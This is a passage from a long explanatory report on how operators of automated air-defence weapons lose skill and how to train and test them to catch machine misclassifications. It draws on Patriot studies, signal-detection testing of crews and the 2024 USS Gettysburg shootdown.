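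These doctors kept examining patients throughout, so a break from practice can't explain the decline. If the AI caused the decline, the more likely explanation is that they came to wait for it to point things out and searched less actively without it. In that case, their judgment or their habit of looking had weakened, and a refresher course on handling the instrument would not help.

The AI may not have caused the decline, though. The study was observational, and patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also carried out more examinations in the second period (1,382, with and without AI) than in the first (795), so tiredness or haste could explain part of the decline. Some critics doubt that doctors who have done thousands of examinations could lose much skill in three months. The result justifies a controlled trial, but it is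 weak evidence for any particular rate of skill loss.

Anthropic published an experiment in January 2026 on skills that people never acquire. In it, 52 software developers, most of them junior, worked on tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise a machine that writes code.

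The quiz followed a single short session, so the difference might shrink with experience. Still, random assignment makes the cause clearer than in the Polish study. The developers and endoscopists are not weapons operators. Their work most resembles that of staff who review targets proposed by software, where a person does part of the analysis and the machine supplies an answer.

### What is known about weapons operators

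There is little direct evidence, and the closest experiments concern military consoles that do not fire weapons. *Digital Procedural Skill Retention for Selected M1A2 Tank Inter-Vehicular Information System (IVIS)* describes 28 soldiers who learned to send reports and map overlays from a tank's computer. After 30 days, the number who could create and send an overlay had fallen by 52%, and the number who could send a report had fallen by 23%.

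Soldiers retained much more in a test of a later Army command console. After eight weeks, their scores on a knowledge test had not fallen, but their hands-on performance had dropped by 10%, a decline that a written test alone would have missed. Most of them (72%) had already used the system in combat, which may explain why they forgot less than the newly taught tank crews.

Fighter crews also risk losing skills when they patrol for months without meeting an enemy. Holt, Schreiber and colleagues (2011) studied skill retention in operational F-16 pilots because of this risk. In *Examining Operational Skill Decay*, they warned that a long, uneventful tour can leave pilots less proficient than peacetime training would. But a fighter pilot on patrol is still flying the aircraft, whereas a missile crew on a quiet watch may do almost nothing related to an engagement.

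*Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) found that operator and unit experience had the most consistent effect on performance after aptitude. This suggests that time on the system helps, but the study did not measure skill decay or show which parts of that experience helped.

No published experiment seems to have trained a missile crew, left it to supervise for several months, and then tested whether it could catch and correct a wrong classification. Crews work as teams, and there is very little research on how team skills fade. A force that wants to know how long its operators stay competent would have to measure it. Findings from pilots and general retention studies justify more concern about operators' judgment than about their handling of the controls.

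### Does moral skill fade too?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral skill, like other skills, depends on practice. People learn to judge when force is right by facing situations that require that judgment, acting, and seeing what follows. If weapons take over decisions about force, soldiers will face fewer such situations and may lose the skill or never develop it, which Vallor calls *moral deskilling*.

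Sigurd Hovd, who takes up her argument, points to institutional structures as a source of ethical deskilling. The Patriot crews of 2003 show how this could happen, because their training left them little room to doubt a shot, regardless of what the software could do. A different institution could give operators of the same machine regular practice in questioning it.

One reply is that most soldiers have seldom or never had to decide whether to kill, even with manual weapons, so moral skill must come largely from elsewhere, such as upbringing, training and the example of officers. Another reply is that combat is a poor way to learn moral skill, because fear and anger can make people callous as easily as wise. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines without those emotions could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Vallor herself allows that technology could also improve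 moral skill, for instance by giving people more time to think.

These replies weaken the general claim that automation will corrupt soldiers, but a narrower worry remains. A supervising operator has to judge whether the evidence justifies a particular shot, and be willing to refuse if it doesn't. Someone who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations may never have refused one. Nobody appears to have measured whether this makes refusal harder for weapons operators, so the claim remains a plausible extrapolation from what happens to other skills.

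### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill does harm only if someone will need it. The airline pilots' trouble navigating by radio beacons matters because a flight computer can fail over dangerous terrain. If the computer never failed, and nobody needed the beacons to check it, airlines could stop teaching pilots to use them.

A force can apply the same test to each task it gives to a weapon. It can stop maintaining the skill for a task if the machine will never hand the task back, with or without notice, and nobody needs the skill to judge the machine's work. Practice won't help either if the machine hands the task back with too little time for a person to act. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about plants that can fail within seconds. They need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should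 build the plant.

No operator could calculate by hand, in the time available, when to launch an interceptor and where it should meet a ballistic missile. If the software fails, the crew needs to recognise the failure and know what to do next. Neither requires being able to work out the intercept, so training time spent on the calculation would be wasted.

The skill operators most need to keep is deciding whether a track labelled as a missile is really a friendly aircraft. They have to make this judgement themselves whenever the system gets the label wrong, and they get no warning, because the console looks the same as when the label is right. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which is short but might be enough for an operator who is in practice and has the right information. The skill is cognitive and depends on accuracy, so it is probably also among those that people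 lose fastest.

The test is hard to apply because it requires predicting that a machine will never hand a task back, even though an enemy is trying to jam, deceive or destroy it. A force that predicts wrongly can restore a skill fairly easily while it still has people who once knew it. After the last of them leaves, it would have to teach the skill from the beginning, without anyone who has done the job.

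## What expert training would involve

To decide whether a track labelled as a missile is really a friendly aircraft, an operator has to understand the machine that applied the label. Expertise in supervising such a machine has four parts:

1. Knowing how its algorithms reach a classification, including which measurements they use and what they compare them with.
2. Knowing where they fail, for example when a friendly jet descends towards the battery without answering the identification query.
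3. Knowing how to question them, which means knowing which display or which other unit could contradict the label, and how long it takes to ask.
4. Knowing when to intervene, and when to leave the system alone because a missile would arrive before anyone could finish checking.

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues studied Patriot crews for the US Army in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). They would also train crews to choose settings that suit the mission and change them as it develops.

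*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses a definition from psychology, under which an expert consistently performs better than others on tasks that represent the job. An operator who can explain the classification software but accepts its mistakes is not an expert by that definition.

*Routine expertise* is fast, correct performance when things are as they appear to be. *Adaptive expertise* is the ability to handle a case that nobody rehearsed, which starts with noticing that the case is unusual. Routine expertise is enough for a crew to engage an obvious ballistic missile, but the crew needs adaptive expertise to doubt that an object is a ballistic missile when it appears where no enemy launcher could have fired one.

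*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) explains the difference with psychologist Gary Klein's model of decision-making. Under time pressure, experienced people recognise a pattern, recall what worked before, and imagine whether it would work now. They rarely list and compare options. An operator who has seen only textbook attacks can match a new track only to textbook patterns, so a friendly jet that moves somewhat like a missile will look like one. Adaptive training has to supply other patterns and teach operators to notice when none of them fits. It also needs a base of routine skill, because a crew still struggling with the console has no attention left for an unusual track.

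### "Rote drills" and the Patriot Vigilance project

The Army board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". Units learned to fight air battles as a fixed routine, much as they learned to pack up and move the battery. The board called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

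In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for a separate study of the human side, which became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. He wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where incidents like the two engagements were almost inevitable, rather than have those engagements analysed again. Hawley, whose team did the study, describes it in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them. The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

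The team first traced the problem to the designers, who had automated one function after another without working out what that left for operators to do, or whether people could do it. Prewar tests had shown that the machine could misclassify tracks, but operators' training and procedures never included those findings, so crews were not taught that it could make this kind of mistake. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

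In October 2004 the team advised Vane on the operators' role and expertise, aiming to have soldiers, not the software, make the firing decisions. The Defense Science Board separately asked for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

The Army soon had an opportunity to apply this advice. It was preparing to test Post-Deployment Build 6, a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults of 2003, and a unit trained for the test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team evaluated the human performance. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley lists five faults:

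- Trainers paid attention to holding the events and neglected what the crews could do afterwards.
- They spent too little effort on air battles, which were the core of the test.
- Their standards were inadequate.
- Their methods did not suit the task.
- They gave crews poor feedback.

In the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". Planners rewrote parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses, so nobody could tell whether a poor result came from the software or from a crew that had not learned to use it. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the upgrade demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

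According to Hawley, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software. He attributes this partly to how the Army divides authority. The independent evaluator can require the programme's managers to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults found in a test, but can only report training faults to the commands that run the training, which don't have to reply.

This account comes from people who had proposed the reforms, and it doesn't count missed objectives or friendly-fire engagements. The Evaluation Center's conclusion gives it some independent support. The unit had completed its exercises, so a force that judges readiness by counting completed exercises could easily believe that its crews were ready.

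### What had changed by 2017, and after

The Army adopted some of the advice. Hawley reported in 2017 that Patriot courses included incidents like those of 2003, along with the new lessons in questioning a classification. He thought perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and he thought it still fell short of what research on expertise suggests for such a complex job.

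In a later study, Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. On a scale where 8 is the most harmful, an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, followed by failure to integrate critical information (5.6) and not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation (5.1). Automation bias averaged 3.0, second from the bottom.

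That low ranking is surprising because the Patriot Vigilance project had treated automation bias as a major part of what went wrong. Soldiers may have been right that ignorance of the system does more damage, since someone who doesn't know how the software fails has little reason to question it. They may also have underestimated a bias that is hard to notice in oneself. Warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about automation bias more than other soldiers, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The interviews show which problems soldiers feared, but not how common those problems were or whether the newer training had reduced them.

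### Months or years

Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took to qualify for a Patriot crew and for two similar jobs. One was that of an en route controller, who directs aircraft between airports.

| Job (as of 2006) | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | about 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | at least 31 months |
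| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

The American figures include as little as four months of learning on the job. More than half of the American assistants' 19-week course covered maintenance, while Israeli training for both positions covered only air battles. Israeli officers first served as assistants, and spent another year in a unit before they could join a crew on alert.

Hawley and colleagues also cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. At that rate, eight months is less than 1,700 hours. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours, depending on what they mean by an expert.

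These numbers give reason to doubt that an eight-month course is long enough, but they do not establish the right length. The 5,000-hour figure does not come from missile crews, and the comparison doesn't show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. Hawley and colleagues say that neither Israel nor the air traffic authority necessarily has the right answer. The kind of practice also matters. *Deliberate practice* means working on relevant tasks under a coach who corrects the trainee promptly. Much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues observed was closer to free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without close supervision. After two years of that, a crew could be fast and confident but still make the wrong decisions.

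### A syllabus: learning where the machine fails

Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven training interventions to build six skills: managing the crew's resources, making decisions, interpreting information, situation awareness, operating the system, and vigilance. The Army Research Laboratory's reports describe the exercises in more detail. Together with the experiments on automation, these reports support a fairly specific training course.

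Expert training would begin by teaching operators how reliable the system is, what causes its errors, and which situations make errors more likely. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments which found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know beforehand what its faults are and what causes them. Automation that was right less than 75% of the time was worse than no automation. To teach crews about a system's faults, developers have to test it outside the conditions it handles well and tell crews plainly what went wrong.

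Expert training would aim for *situation-specific trust*, a form of calibrated trust in which operators rely on the same label more in some circumstances than in others. A crew might accept "ballistic missile" for a track that rises from enemy territory during a raid, but check it when friendly aircraft are due home along that route. Hawley and colleagues doubt that even well-prepared operators can always make this distinction and call for more research on it.

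Trainees then need hard cases to practise on, and these scenarios make up most of the curriculum. Hawley and Mares estimate that after about three uses with the same group, trainees recognise a scenario and start to play it as a game. A crew that trained once a week would therefore need 17 or 18 scenarios a year. The scenarios should vary the cause of the error, the signs that reveal it and the type of aircraft, because trainees who only replayed the shootdowns of 2003 would learn to look for a Tornado and might miss some other friendly aircraft.

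Some scenarios should make the machine itself fail without warning. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of error exposure in an experiment published in 2008, in which 24 participants supervised a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some had experienced the aid's rare failures in training. The experimenters recorded how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a recommendation, which measures complacency more directly than counting missed failures. Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more, though the training did not eliminate complacency. Those who followed wrong advice tended to be highly complacent.

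This is the best direct evidence for any item in the syllabus, but it comes from a small laboratory study that didn't involve weapons and can't show whether the effect would last through months of quiet watches. But if the system fails in every exercise, crews may learn to distrust it and hesitate during a real raid. A sensible course would mix sessions full of errors with long, dull ones in which threats and faults are about as rare as on duty, and would tell trainees afterwards which kind each session was.

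Trainees should also practise with less help from the machine. In a manual system, people start with simple situations and work up to harder ones. Automation often removes those early steps. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether an operator must first learn the job on a less automated system. They also report Klein's warning that software that filters information can hide cues from new operators, who then never learn which ones matter.

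Nobody can practise intercepting a ballistic missile by hand, but trainees can practise identifying a track without the system's label. An instructor could hide the label, show the track's speed, height and path, and ask the trainee to identify it and say why. The instructor would then reveal the label, and the two would work out any disagreement with it. The evidence for this exercise is indirect. Endsley's work on the out-of-the-loop problem suggests that trainees will understand more if they commit to an answer before they see the system's.

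### A syllabus: crews, feedback and refreshers

A crew of individually skilled operators can still fail, as the order to bring launchers to ready showed. Airlines train crews in *crew resource management*, which means using all the people, information and equipment available. It includes planning together, sharing out tasks and speaking up about risks. Hawley and Mares suggest adapting it for missile crews. Exercises could require whoever gives an order to state its purpose, and the crew to say how the system will respond in its current mode.

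Researchers studying Army aircrews found that training in crew coordination significantly improved performance, about as much as keeping the same people together in one crew. Like missile crews, aircrews are small groups that share a fast, dangerous task with a machine. But aircrews sit together, whereas a Patriot engagement also involves people at a separate headquarters, so missile units would need to include the headquarters in the exercise.

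Every exercise needs a review that explains why each decision was good or bad. This is particularly important when a machine is involved, because an operator who accepts all of the machine's labels will score well in an exercise where they are all correct. The instructor has to ask what evidence the operator used, and correct bad reasoning even when it led to the right shot. This requires instructors who have recent experience of the job and can also teach. At the American air traffic academy, many exercises had about two instructors for each student, one to coach and the other to check particular skills.

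Refreshers should start early. One Patriot battalion's training programme described air-battle skills as "highly perishable", and Hawley and Mares recommend reviewing the basics if more than about a month passes between a soldier's initial course and crew training. Accuracy and judgement seem to fade faster than speed, so a refresher that only repeats console drills would mainly maintain speed, the skill that needs it less. Experienced crews need to practise on new, ambiguous tracks and have time to discuss tactics and compare cases, which is how Norman thinks people reorganise what they know into expert understanding.

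A software update may make an operator's knowledge of the system's weaknesses out of date, for example if it changes how the system classifies tracks. Besides getting a list of new features, crews should therefore work through old hard cases on the new version to see which results have changed. Experience with Post-Deployment Build 6 suggests that they should keep training until they meet the performance objectives, even if they have attended every session. Operators already have trouble keeping up. When Drzymala and colleagues asked soldiers which skill would most help supervision, several named better memory or quicker ways to absorb information, because they had so much to read to stay current.

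### Operators as handlers

All of this assumes that people start learning to use a system only once it is finished. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood would involve operators earlier. His *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares an opaque AI system to a military dog and its operator to the dog's handler. A handler can't see into the dog's mind, but knows from long acquaintance when it is likely to misbehave, and decides when to let it off the leash. Wood argues that operators can rely on the same kind of familiarity when nobody can fully explain what the software is doing.

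Under the handler model, operators work with a system while engineers are still training it. They learn what data it trains on, what mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them. They also try to trick or "break" it to discover its limits first-hand. After each deployment, they help find out what went wrong and have some say in how engineers retrain it. Wood holds handlers responsible for what the system does, as a dog's handler is responsible for the dog, and expects them to refuse to use it where it would be too dangerous.

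Trying to break the system is the part of the model most useful for training. It is a form of error exposure in which trainees choose the errors, so they see many failures in a short time, which they would not on ordinary duty, and they know each one is a failure because they set it up. The rest of the model relies on an analogy, which Wood presents as a sketch and has not tested on operators.

Wood concedes that familiarity alone may not make a system predictable and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. He notes that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behavior correctly. An operator's "gut feeling" could therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate, leaving their trust poorly calibrated. A fault in networked software can also occur on many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake is usually local. People get attached to machines, too, and Wood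 cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. To keep operators willing to lose a machine, he would have them train with the software before engineers install it in that machine.

Software updates make the dog-handler model harder to apply. A dog changes slowly and in its handler's presence, whereas an update can change a classifier overnight. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error on 1 track in 1,000, and an operator sees 2,000 tracks between updates. The operator will see two such errors on average, with about a 14% chance of seeing none, and can learn from an error only if someone later establishes that the label was wrong. With frequent updates, familiarity from ordinary use would nearly always be out of date, and an operator who relied on it might look for weaknesses that engineers had already removed and miss new ones.

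Wood's proposal that handlers take part in retraining would help when changes are few, but it gets harder to carry out as the number of operators grows. One dog has one or two handlers, but hundreds of crews may use the same classifier, and only a few operators could work with the engineers. Everyone else would have to learn from those few, and would have the second-hand knowledge that Wood considers insufficient. His account of responsibility also becomes weaker, because it is much less fair to hold handlers answerable for a system that a supplier replaced last week than for one they helped to train and know well.

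A force could keep much of the benefit by saving the cases in which operators had made earlier versions fail. It would run each new version on all of them, give crews the ones where the result had changed, and have a few experienced operators look for new failures before release. A minor correction to a display might need an hour of this. A newly trained classifier would need something close to the original course, and a force without time for that would have a reason to update less often.

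### Can training make supervision reliable?

Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, an objection Hawley and colleagues take up from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. He also observed that engineers may not know how a system will behave under a fault they can predict but have never seen. He added that once an abnormal event enters the training programme, repetition makes it routine. Crews then treat it as one more known fault instead of a sign of what else might happen.

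The usual proposal is to teach general wariness as well as knowledge of particular faults. Organisations such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines treat near misses as warnings about the whole system, and they let the people with the most expertise make decisions regardless of rank. Hawley and colleagues want missile units to adopt these habits. This approach is reasonable but largely untested for weapons. Training with varied scenarios may help more than the airline pilots' practice with faulty instruments did, but a force should assume that some failures will surprise even its best crews.

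Crews also move on before they become expert because of how armies manage people. Research offers two partial solutions. If units can't keep crews together, they can combine thorough individual training with training in crew coordination, which compensated for much of the turnover in Army aviation. Armies can also keep individuals in the job longer. Hawley and colleagues point to the Army's warrant officer pilots, who spend their careers as expert aviators, while commissioned officers go on to staff and command posts.

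The 2019 interviews suggest that the Army's trainers had much more Patriot experience than its operators. The eight trainers interviewed averaged 13 years with the system, and the 15 operators averaged 2.9. Experienced soldiers are needed as teachers, but a force that wants expertise at the console could also assign some of them there during high-risk periods, or have them supervise new crews on duty, as experienced air traffic controllers do with apprentices.

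Hawley's doubt is the most serious, because he spent years arguing for better training. In 2006 he and his colleagues thought that good design and training could manage, but not remove, the risks of supervisory control. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He thought people were very poor at staying vigilant and maintaining the broad awareness they need to intervene. He wrote that reliably supervising a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

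Training can teach an operator to recognise a doubtful track, but it can't keep anyone alert through months in which nothing happens, or add seconds to an engagement. The British account gives the crew that shot down the Tornado about a minute to respond, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. A practised operator might be able to query the classification and call another unit within a minute. With only ten seconds, the most training could provide is quick recognition that something doesn't fit and a rule about what to do then.

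Crews still need expert training despite Hawley's doubt. He also observes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew will not overrule it. A better-trained crew would catch some errors, but nobody has measured how many. Until someone does, commanders who let the system fire by itself should plan for its supervisors to miss some of its mistakes, however well trained they are.

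## Testing the competence of operators and crews

An armed force can learn how many of a weapon's mistakes a crew will miss only by planting some and counting those the crew misses. Forces already test their crews regularly, but a crew can pass much of a typical test by carrying out procedures correctly, and the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had mostly followed theirs.

### Courses, tests and certificates

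Completing a course shows that someone attended and did the exercises, which was not enough for the unit that trained for Patriot's Post-Deployment Build 6. A *competency test* is a measured performance that an operator or crew must pass before being allowed to operate the system. *Certification* is a decision by someone in authority that a person, crew or unit is fit for a job. It usually relies on tests, but it can cover more than skill. In Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, a senior US Navy official said fleet commanders certify units to deploy only if those units are "manned, trained and equipped" for the mission.

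Some certificates belong to individuals. Burke (2024), in *First enlisted US Air Force air defense artillery fire control officers certified*, describes a three-week course for fire control officers that ended in a four-day exercise. Someone who passes can take that qualification to another unit. A crew's certificate covers people who passed together, so it becomes weaker evidence of the crew's competence each time one of them leaves.

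### How a Patriot unit and an airline pilot qualify

The US Army's Patriot manuals set out 12 "gunnery tables", sets of tasks that a unit works through in order. Tables I to IV are for beginners, V to VIII are intermediate and IX to XII are advanced. A unit qualifies to deploy at Table VIII, as a battalion's master evaluator explained in the U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification*. The Army can therefore send a battery to war before it has completed the advanced tables. The scheme was still in use in September 2025, when *Chief Explains Air Defense Artillery Table VIII* (ShirleyJones, 2025) described it as a test of how well a unit works together.

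To certify on Table VIII, a unit surveys a site, sets up the battery safely, establishes communications, maintains its equipment and manages an air battle. Units typically do this twice a year, according to the U.S. Army's *4-3 ADA Conducts Certification Training*. Only the air battle involves judging tracks, so most of the certification has little to do with supervising the software.

DVIDS's *ADA batteries keep Patriot missiles going* reports that one battery completed a certification with "all first-time go's". In Army tests, soldiers get a "go" or a "no-go" on each task, and those who get a no-go normally retrain and try again. This scoring works well for setting up a launcher, which either meets the standard or doesn't. It works less well for judgment, because a crew can make the right decision about one doubtful track by luck.

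Airlines offer a useful comparison because their pilots also supervise automation and keep having to requalify. The table gives the American rules for captains.

| | Patriot unit, Table VIII | US airline captain |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The Army, in its gunnery manuals | The federal aviation regulator |
| Who takes the test | The unit | The individual pilot |
| How often | Typically twice a year | A proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or simulator training every 6 |
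| What counts as failure | A "no-go" on a required task | Unsatisfactory flying, after any repeat the examiner allows |
| What happens next | More training and another attempt; the unit needs the pass to qualify for deployment | The airline may not use the pilot until they pass |

An airline can replace a captain who fails a competence test, but a commander with only one battery may have to keep it on duty after it fails, because the alternative is no defence. The force should then at least record who accepted the risk and restrict what the battery may do until it passes.

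Airline checks also have a weakness that tests of weapons operators could easily share. In a 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, 18 airline pilots faced emergencies in a simulator, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. They responded well when an emergency came in the form familiar from their training, but more slowly and much less consistently when the same emergency came unexpectedly. Weapons operators who know what the examiner will do may likewise pass a test without being ready for a surprise.

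The Army's Table XII comes closer to a realistic test. It imitates the unit's own operating environment, according to the U.S. Army's *Train as you Fight*, which describes the first battery in the Pacific to pass it. But even a realistic test measures how well a crew supervises the system only if the system makes mistakes during it.

### What a test of supervision has to measure

A supervisor can fail by accepting a wrong classification (a *miss*) or by overriding a correct one (a *false alarm*). Examiners have to count these separately. If the system labels 90 of the 100 tracks in an exercise correctly and 10 wrongly, the supervisor can make at most 10 misses and 90 false alarms.

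| | Crew A, which accepts every label | Crew B, which questions some |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct labels overridden | 0 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| Correct decisions in total | 90 | 90 |

Both crews score 90%, although Crew A did nothing that the machine couldn't have done without it.

Counting catches alone would also mislead, because a crew can catch every wrong label by rejecting all of them. Psychologists handle this with a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

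$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong labels that the crew catches and $F$ is the share of correct labels that it overrides. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Crew B has $H = 0.80$ and $F = 0.09$, so its $d'$ is about 2.2. A third crew that caught 95% of wrong labels but overrode 29% of correct ones would also score about 2.2, because it would distinguish correct labels from wrong ones about as well as Crew B but override more readily.

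This difference affects what a commander should do about a poor result. A crew that overrides too readily may need only a clearer rule about when to do so, whereas a crew with a low $d'$ needs training or better information. Examiners should also count friendly aircraft labelled as missiles separately from missiles labelled as friendly, because a crew might be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other, and the two errors have very different consequences.

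An operator may also have to refuse a recommendation when the system has identified the target correctly, for example if it recommends firing at a hostile drone while a friendly jet is close behind. The exercise should mix such cases with others in which the recommendation looks odd but is sound, since a crew that expects a trick may start to refuse everything. For each case, examiners can record how long the crew took and what it checked, which would reveal whether a correct answer was a guess.

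Speaking up needs its own test because it depends on rank and habit as much as on knowledge. An examiner could ask a senior officer to give a mistaken launch order, then note who objects, how soon, and whether they persist if nobody answers. The US Navy expects its crews to speak up in this way and calls it *forceful backup*. A person who doubts the order but stays silent fails the test, even if someone else stops the launch.

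### How little ten out of ten proves

Suppose a crew catches all ten errors that examiners planted. If its true miss rate is $m$, and each error is an independent trial, the chance of this perfect score is $(1-m)^{10}$. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Examiners can therefore be 95% confident only that the crew misses no more than about a quarter of such errors. If the crew caught more errors in a row, examiners could set a lower limit on its miss rate.

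| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A crew that misses no errors needs 59 trials to show a miss rate below 5%, but a crew that misses one needs 93.

Weak crews can also pass a short test. A crew that misses one error in five has about a one in nine chance of catching all ten errors in a ten-error test. Requiring crews to catch 59 in a row solves that problem but fails many good crews, since one that misses only 2% of errors would pass just 30% of the time. A fairer test would use more errors and allow a few misses.

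A Patriot unit that is evaluated twice a year, with ten planted errors each time, would need three years to face 59 of them, and many of its soldiers would have left by then.

A simulator could present 59 errors in a few days, but so many errors in a short time change how people behave. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1 in 100 did, they missed 30%. A missile crew that has just caught three planted errors will look hard for a fourth, so its score is little guide to how it would perform on a quiet watch. The errors in such a session are also not independent trials, so 59 catches are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

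Airport security services test screeners during ordinary work by projecting images of fictional weapons onto their X-ray displays. A force could similarly spread planted errors over many routine watches, but a false track on a live weapon's console could lead to a real launch. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes a supervisor waking two missile operators late at night aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. One of them first thought it was an exercise, although they had never had an unplanned missile drill at that hour. The ship appears to be the carrier USS Saratoga, which hit a Turkish destroyer with two missiles during a surprise drill in 1992, killing five people. Surprise tests therefore need consoles that physically cannot fire and another unit to provide the defence meanwhile.

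Pooling results across crews gives a larger sample. If 20 crews each catch all ten errors in a test, that makes 200 catches without a miss, and their average miss rate is probably below 1.5%. This estimate helps in judging a training course or deciding how far commanders should rely on supervision at all. It can't certify any one crew, because an average of 1% could mean that every crew misses 1% of errors, or that 19 crews miss none and the other misses 20%.

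If supervisory judgment fades as fast as accuracy did in the 2025 review of procedural skills, a crew that passes a test and then only watches could, by the next test six months later, lose nearly half of what it gained. Planting five errors a month would give 60 in a year and show a decline much sooner than a large annual test. Examiners would have to give recent results more weight, though, because an error caught eleven months ago is poor evidence of how the crew would perform today.

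### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets over the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

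The group had passed its tests. In August 2024 Gettysburg took part in COMPTUEX, a multi-week exercise that *Truman COMPTUEX Marks 10th NATO Scenario in Pre-Deployment Training* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2024) calls the group's "final training and certification event". A separate command, Carrier Strike Group 4, trains and assesses groups before they deploy, so the examiners came from outside the group.

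Gettysburg nonetheless had little practice with the ships and aircraft it was to protect. A shortage of refuelling ships cut a planned ten-day group sail to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reported that one official in the group told investigators they never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined the others in the Red Sea on 18 December.

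The Gettysburg's equipment was also failing. The most detailed account, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, describes repeated losses of Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment failed intermittently, sometimes showing out-of-date information. Nobody had properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch that night didn't know IFF wasn't working.

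The carrier's jets left to attack Houthi targets at about 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December. Gettysburg had not helped plan the strike, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Link 16 then failed for about three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

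Ships and aircraft spent several hours defending the group against cruise missiles and drones, according to Fabey in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. They shot down two missiles and two drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

As the jets came back, the crew was changing shifts in Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which they fight the ship. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had a fault. Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

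The ship fired at 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. GMT. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second pilot accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

At 11.25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as an enemy missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain on the group's staff gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

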